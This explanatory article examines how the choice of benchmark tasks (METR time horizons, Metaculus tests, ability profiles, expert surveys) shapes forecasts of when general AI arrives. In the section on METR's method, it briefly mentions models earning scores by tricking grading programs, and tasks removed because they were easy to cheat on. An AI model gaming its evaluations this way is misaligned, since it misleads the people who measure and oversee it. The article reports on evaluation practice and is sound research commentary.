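# How the Choice of Benchmark Tasks Shapes Forecasts of General AI

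## How a forecast of general AI is built from benchmark tasks

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most of the work people do, at least as well as they do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers several ways to forecast when it will arrive, including expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extension of measured trends. To extend a trend, a forecaster gives AI systems a set of tasks, records how the results improve from one generation of models to the next, fits a line, and finds the date at which the line reaches a level that stands for general AI.

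When a forecaster extends a trend in benchmark results, other people can check the measurements. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts this method with reasoning from first principles, in which the forecaster asks what resources the human brain uses, how much training data exists for a skill and how expensive it is to give a model feedback on its performance. But nobody can test a model on all human work, so a forecaster who extends trends has to use a sample of tasks, and the forecast date depends on which tasks are in the sample.

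A task family is a group of tasks of one kind, such as coding, driving or legal drafting. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The reference set is all the tasks behind a forecast, whether they come from one benchmark or several dozen.

### Five steps from tasks to a date

The forecaster defines the target, chooses tasks, scores models on them, reduces the scores to one number per model, and extends the trend in that number to a threshold. The choice of tasks affects every step.

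A forecast of general AI starts with a definition of the term, before anyone writes a test. A common definition, which OpenAI uses in its charter, is a system that can do "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make up "most". Forecasters who take it to mean all paid work have to include nursing and plumbing, which they could leave out if they counted only work done at a computer.

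The careful way to choose tasks is to draw them from a list of human work, usually O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and activities that make up roughly 900 occupations. If the draw is random, the forecaster can at least say what the sample represents. Few benchmarks are built this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 12.3% took their items only from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Random sampling was used, at least in part, in 17.1%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

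Scoring narrows the choice of tasks further. Most of the benchmarks in that review, 81.3%, relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, which favours tasks that have one. A score also means little without a human baseline, the measured time or success of people on the same tasks, and only 32.4% of the benchmarks had one. The best-known baselines come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that pays programmers to do its test tasks and times them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of speeding up a Python trading tool, which took people about eight hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and it might be hard to find anyone with a job who would take it on. Short tasks are cheaper to include, and there are more of them.

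Errors in the baselines affect the trend less than they affect the estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis and included the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted the estimates for individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the speed of the trend changed by less than 10% in every variation. The errors could distort the trend itself if stronger programmers had done the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

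The next job is to get from many scores to one number. An average percentage works within a single benchmark until the benchmark saturates, that is, until the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) traces saturation to the limited range of difficulty in any one test: a weak model fails everything, a strong one passes everything, and neither result shows how weak or how strong. METR gets round this by mixing tasks that take people seconds with tasks that take many hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

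p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a skilled person needs, b the steepness of the curve, and h the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the time horizon. Take an invented model with h at four hours and b at 1. It succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve is flat at both ends, so tasks that a model almost always solves or almost always fails say little about where h lies. The tasks in the middle settle it, and a reference set with few tasks of that length gives an unsteady answer.

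*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead estimates one capability score per AI model from its results on many benchmarks. Extending the trend in these scores gives around 4.4 units by October 2028. The statistical model defines the unit, so a reader has to look at the benchmark tasks to learn what a system scoring 4.4 could do.

The last step is to extend the trend into the future. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from one hour to two takes up as much room as the step from ten to twenty, and a quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line. If the time horizon is h today and doubles every D months, it will reach a threshold T in D × log₂(T/h) months.

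Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast the longest horizon that AI models would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. In January the longest was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and settled on a median of 24 hours. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The forecast was a little low, but it is hard to say by how much because METR had updated its task set in the meantime. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports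 that the update added tasks far longer than any in the original set.

A straight line also assumes that equal proportional increases in task length are equally hard to gain, which is not true of METR's tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. The difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the slope in the historical trend comes from the lengths of the tasks that happened to be used.

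Finally, the forecast depends on the threshold, which sets how well and how reliably models must do the tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) extends a logistic curve for text-based tasks from the labour market and projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most of them by 2030, at a quality that is just sufficient. The same curve projects near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker by 2035. The dates differ only because the second threshold requires better work and fewer failures on the same tasks.

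### From chess to tasks that take hours

Researchers have changed their reference tasks several times, usually after machines had mastered the old ones. Chess was an early reference task. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Go took until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's learning methods, unlike Deep Blue's, carried over to other board games, but they did not produce a system that could do a wide range of work.

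In the 2010s, image recognition became the most closely watched test of AI. The standard benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and by 2015 the best programs made fewer errors on it than a practised human. Many people expected jobs that consist of looking at images to be automated next. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals did adopt image-reading software, but they kept hiring radiologists, whose work includes many tasks besides reading scans.

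Exam questions became benchmark tasks with the arrival of large language models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which appeared in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from genetics to international law. Lee reports that the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the score because it had stopped rising. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can hardly exceed 93%. Models with expert-level scores proved to be useful assistants, not the substitutes for experts that their scores had suggested, and a search for harder exams began. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's observation that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that exams put most weight on what language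 models are good at.

None of these tests gave forecasters a trend they could extend to general AI. Holden Karnofsky made this complaint on his blog Cold Takes in 2021. A demographer can extend the growth of world population to ten billion, but transformative AI did not feel like something the world was "trending toward" from year to year. Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor, seemed to supply the missing trend. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, most posts about the chart of this trend imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

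The results so far are impressive but uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's November figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. This performance is far below a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, but the tasks differ too.

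### Three ways in which a set can mislead

A reference set can leave out task families that matter. METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, a chore most adults manage easily, when the longest horizon on software was about five hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that METR's original tasks all came from software engineering and research. Measuring those tasks more carefully would not have revealed the weakness at making coffee. The original tasks also left out judgement. When METR added open-ended tasks in November 2026, it asked models to design new evaluations for its own staff, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. Leaving out a family makes the forecast date too early unless the target does not need that family or models improve at it as fast as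 they do at the included tasks.

A set can also contain the right families in the wrong proportions. Suppose a test for a receptionist has 90 questions on correcting letters and 10 on handling telephone calls. A system that gets 95% of the letters and 30% of the calls right scores 88.5%. If the job is one-fifth letters and four-fifths calls, the same system handles only 43% of it, so the score is about twice what it should be even though no family is missing. The balance between easier and harder tasks can be wrong too. METR's set had so few very long tasks in spring 2026 that, as METR's Joel Becker told Lee, adding or removing a single one could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the seven-month pace. Unlike omission, bad weighting can make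 a forecast too late as easily as too early.

Benchmark tasks may also be easier than the work they stand for. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Examiners tend to choose round numbers for such exams, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle the figures in a real invoice. Agent benchmarks also simplify the work. Their tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while at work, as Lee notes, tasks depend on one another, goals change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

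Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of the difference. At 80% success, the task lengths implied by benchmark trends are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times those in Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a capability index rather than from direct tests of the same models, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would delay the forecast date by about three years at seven months per doubling, or a year and a half at the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues now report. These estimates hold only if the gap stays constant, and Naam finds that it widened between June and October 2026. If task lengths grow more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, the delay needed to correct the forecast will keep growing.

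## How the definition of general AI decides which tasks count

Whether a gap in the reference set is an error depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's trouble with making coffee hardly matters to a forecast of when AI will take over AI research, but it matters a lot to a forecast of when machines will be able to do all paid work. Forecasters mainly use four kinds of definition, based on a handful of named tests, a profile of mental abilities, economically valuable work, or AI research alone. The choice of definition determines most of the tasks in the reference set.

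### A short list of tests

Two 2020 questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, each define general AI by four tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) uses the easier tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) uses the harder ones, which Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces.

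| | Weak question | Full question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% on average across all subjects of MMLU |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% at the first attempt on the interview-level problems in APPS |
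| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if they cannot tell. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences in which matching a pronoun to the right noun requires common sense, and APPS is a collection of programming exercises. A single system has to pass all four tests on a list, so four specialised programs would not qualify.

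Such a list is attractive because outsiders can check it. They can see whether the model car is finished even if they disagree about whether the system is intelligent, so a forecast with this target can turn out to be clearly wrong.

Models have nominally passed some of the tests. The best MMLU score is just above the threshold. The APPS exercises are much shorter than the software tasks that models now complete, so they are unlikely to be an obstacle. On the easier list, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, when about 600 would have been enough. But it was trained on an enormous amount of text, and nobody outside OpenAI could show that this included fewer than ten SAT exams. In 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, a much easier test than two hours of hostile questioning. Both questions are still open because no system has met every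 requirement on either list.

The forecasts have not followed these successes. In February 2025, the median date was 2026 for the weak question and 4 April 2030 for the full one. By October, the medians had moved to August 2027 and October 2033. The weak median moved later still, to June 2028 in mid-2026, before moving earlier again. The latest medians on Metaculus are 3 September 2027 for the weak question, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029, and 15 April 2030 for the full question, 11 days later than in February 2025.

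This is expected with a list of tests, because a system qualifies only once it has passed all of them. The date therefore depends on whichever of the four takes longest to pass, probably the model car or the two-hour conversation, and passing MMLU early doesn't bring it forward. Somebody also has to run the tests, and companies gain little by making their best models explore an Atari game from the 1980s. That may be part of the reason the weak median moved later.

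A system could also pass every test and still not be general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market, put the chance of this at 76%. The number is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable, since a model that cannot develop new abilities might pass all four tests.

### A profile of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to sort human abilities into broad groups. Each domain has a weight of 10%, and a total score of 100% counts as general AI.

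According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that concern the body and the senses. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to handle physical objects, which assembling the Ferrari requires.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
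|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory, storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory, retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, or about one point a month. At that pace, it would reach 100% around the beginning of 2029. Two data points are a poor basis for any forecast, but the scores in separate domains reveal a worse problem. Reading and mathematics already have the maximum score, so they cannot raise the total further. Scores for memory storage, retrieval and speed did not change, so extending their trends would never bring them to the maximum.

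Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a related reason. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points for speed, although it cannot retain anything new between sessions. Reynolds adds that long context windows and retrieval from an external store obscure this weakness in many models.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten domains and changes the way of averaging them. It uses the generalised mean

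M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where the x's are the domain scores as fractions and p sets how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. With p at 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weak domains count for more, and at p = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, which is zero if any single domain is zero. For GPT-5 the result is 57% at p = 1, 49% at p = 0.5 and nothing at p = 0. The proposal averages over values of p from −1 to 1, which brings GPT-5 down to less than 25%. (It quotes the ordinary average as 58%, one point more than the domain scores add up to.)

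The harsher average is too sensitive to the weakest domain. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 1%, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to 39%. Averaging over many values of p reduces the jump without removing it, so a trend in the new score depends heavily on how testers mark the worst domain. Both methods give 100% only to a system with full marks in every domain, but they measure progress towards that score differently, and forecasters extrapolate from that progress.

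Scores for newer models are scarce, so the zero for memory may be out of date. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its figures from the table by Hendrycks and colleagues.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in the profile's favour that psychologists fixed its structure in advance, so a developer cannot drop the weak domains after seeing the results. The paper also notes that the definition excludes autonomous action and leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

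A more basic objection is that psychologists built the theory from how people's test scores correlate. An adult who is excellent at mathematics can normally remember what happened yesterday, so a few tests reveal a lot about the person's other abilities. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but none in memory storage. The same tests may therefore represent a much narrower range of abilities in a machine than in a person.

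### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, in which human-level performance is enough. They judge systems by measured task performance, not by whether the systems pursue their own goals or transform the economy.

Many people ask about general AI because they want to know what will happen to jobs, wages and growth, and this definition is directly about work. O*NET already provides a list of tasks for it, and task sets now exist to test whether AI meets it.

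Whether an AI system can do "most" work can depend on how work is counted. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and an AI system can do 60 of them. If those 60 tasks take up 40% of working hours and earn 45% of wages, the system can do most of the work by number of tasks, but less than half by hours or wages. Automation also changes the value of work. When a machine does a job cheaply, the price of that job falls, so it makes up a smaller part of the valuable work that is left.

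To keep the standard from shifting over time, survey designers compare machines with human workers from a fixed year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey whose standard required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The survey used O*NET for its list of tasks.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, uses a newer and stricter definition. The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that they would, the median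 date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

The same experts expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, about twenty years before they expected AI to do the rest of office work. Both forecasts may have been too cautious. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed, METR had already estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

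### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has come close to running an experiment on how the definition of general AI affects forecasts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people they contacted, and assigned questions at random. One question, answered by 1,714 people, was when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, answered by 774, was when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, the researchers told people to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service in which being human is an advantage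 in itself.

| Year of survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

A gap like the 69-year one in 2023 had already appeared in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. In 2023, even the dates for a 10% chance were ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

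Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%, so none of the dates is an ordinary median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysed the raw answers and found the same gap between tasks and occupations. People who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. The others were asked for the probability within a given number of years, and their median answer for 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

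This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why people answered otherwise, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs before answering. They estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last.

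In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offer two further explanations. People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also have answered the question about occupations as if it were about adoption, contrary to the instructions. This second mistake is easy to make, since even Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

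The explanation based on physical work fits less well with what people wrote. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often gave answers in computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), ahead of science and healthcare. Many researchers were apparently thinking of work much like their own. It seems more likely that people asked about a specific job think of everything its holder does, including the parts nobody would list as a task. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views to begin with, but the questions differed in several ways, and the survey cannot separate the effects of those differences.

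The threshold seems to affect people's forecasts less than the kind of thing they are asked to imagine. The 2019 survey allowed machines to fail at almost one task in ten, but its date for a 50% chance was 2060, nearly the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which required machines to do every task. The form of the answer also made a large difference. In 2023, people who named a year for all tasks put the 50% point 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years put it 34 years away.

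Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a date of 2073. Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Of seven papers that cited either result, six reported it alone. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace's *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. The 2023 dates are now old, and the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is more informative than either date.

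### The automation of AI research

A definition based on AI research needs the smallest set of tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the term "superhuman AI researcher" for roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026, all of them expected this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Metaculus lists their post among the factors that bring its own date for general AI closer, although none of Metaculus's four tests involves research.

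Supporters of this target argue that if AI can improve AI, other abilities may follow quickly, so a forecaster can concentrate on one profession and set aside tasks such as nursing and driving. Under this definition, METR's emphasis on software is much less of a fault, although software tasks still cover only part of the profession. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI first to speed up programming, then to handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally to carry out whole cycles of research. Coding benchmarks are a fair guide to the first stage, but the last also requires judgement about which experiments are worth the time and computing power, which was the weak point on METR's open-ended tasks.

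Forecasters disagree about how much automating AI research would speed up AI progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report mentions two bottlenecks that coding tests leave out. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model. If these bottlenecks keep the acceleration modest, a forecast of when AI research will be automated covers only one occupation, and a forecaster interested in other occupations still has to measure how well AI does them.

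## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR ranks its tasks by how long they take skilled people, so forecasters can put models as different as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and the agents of 2026 on one scale. The results still depend on which tasks are in the set, and METR has changed its set twice.

### From task times to a time horizon

The original set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 of them, which take a person 30 seconds at most, to measure models from before 2023 that could do almost nothing longer. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. One of these is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes). Another is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write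 a script that does it (56 minutes). The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench. A program can grade all 170 tasks.

METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and gave them much the same instructions and tools as the models. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks. METR counts only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours has a length of two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no successful attempt.

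Each model then tries every task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts per task, two fewer than in the original study. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, the model succeeds if it reaches a level that represents human performance. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the model earned its score by tricking the grading program.

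The next step is to fit the success curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), to each model's results. Another way of writing the same curve makes it easier to see what happens when a task is twice as long:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

As before, p is the chance of success, t the task length and h the time horizon. The steepness β equals b · ln 2.

Suppose h is 100 minutes and β is 0.6. For a 200-minute task, log₂(100/200) is −1, so p is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. For a 50-minute task, p is about 65%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. When p is 0.8, the exponential term is 1/4, so log₂(h/t) is ln 4/0.6, or 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 100/2^2.31, or about 20 minutes, which is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in the real models they tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

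The curve's steepness matters too. If β were 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be 100 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be about 45. The original curve, with β at 0.6, gives a 99% horizon of 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. A lead researcher on the time-horizon paper, in a list of its limitations for METR, estimates that measuring them would require about 300 very varied tasks of each length, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

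A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. Some of METR's tasks are close variants of one another, in groups of up to 20. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its group's size, so a group of 16 variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often taken to mean that a model can work on its own for that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply an even chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results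 on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, a 3,300-fold increase in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the leading models and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They extended the trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and expected a model to reach that horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

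### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026 METR released a new set of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, revised 53, and removed 15 that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Human completion times were available for only five of these 31, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR tested 14 models on the new set, and most of their time horizons changed.

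| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon on 228 tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Switching to the new tasks lowered the older models' time horizons and raised the newer models', so the trend became steeper. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grows 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones, which shortens the doubling time from about 5.6 months to 5.0.

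METR had also replaced the software it used to run the tests, but this explains little of the change. When METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, the model's time horizon still fell by 35%.

The effect on the overall trend depends on where the line starts:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time on 170 tasks | Doubling time on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
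| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-term trend hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. For models since 2023, progress looked considerably faster on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the intervals show how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks had been in the old set.

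These doubling times produce forecasts that differ by up to about a year and a half. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was five doublings short of a one-month horizon. Models would reach that horizon in the summer of 2028 at 196 days per doubling, in September 2027 at 131 days, and in February 2027 at 89 days.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and suggested on that basis a median estimate of three years until general AI. It also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, made up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

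METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues used much longer tasks and found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold growth a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, rounds the best public models' 27 hours up to about a working week and notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

Comparing the headline figures from the two sets gives a different growth rate. The rise from 320 minutes in November 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 2.3 doublings in a year, or one every five months. If horizons on the new tasks had doubled every 3.6 months all year, the best model of November 2025 would have had a horizon of less than three hours on them, about half of Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the 228 tasks. The new tasks may be harder than earlier tasks of the same length, or Claude Opus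 4.5 may have been well above the trend. Either way, a forecaster should take the starting point and the doubling time from the same set. If both come from the November 2026 figures, a one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings away, and models would reach it around September 2027.

### Why a few tasks can move a horizon by hours

METR needed longer tasks because the best models were failing too few of its existing ones. Most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, progress from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months.

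In March 2026 METR published a check of its own statistics and concluded that the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The set had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. If many tasks of a certain length happen to be about the same topic, a model that is good at that topic gets a longer time horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have benefited in this way. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the newer model on these problems,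 and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR points out that Claude Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation in general, which these problems require, so strength at one kind of task apparently added almost five hours to its horizon.

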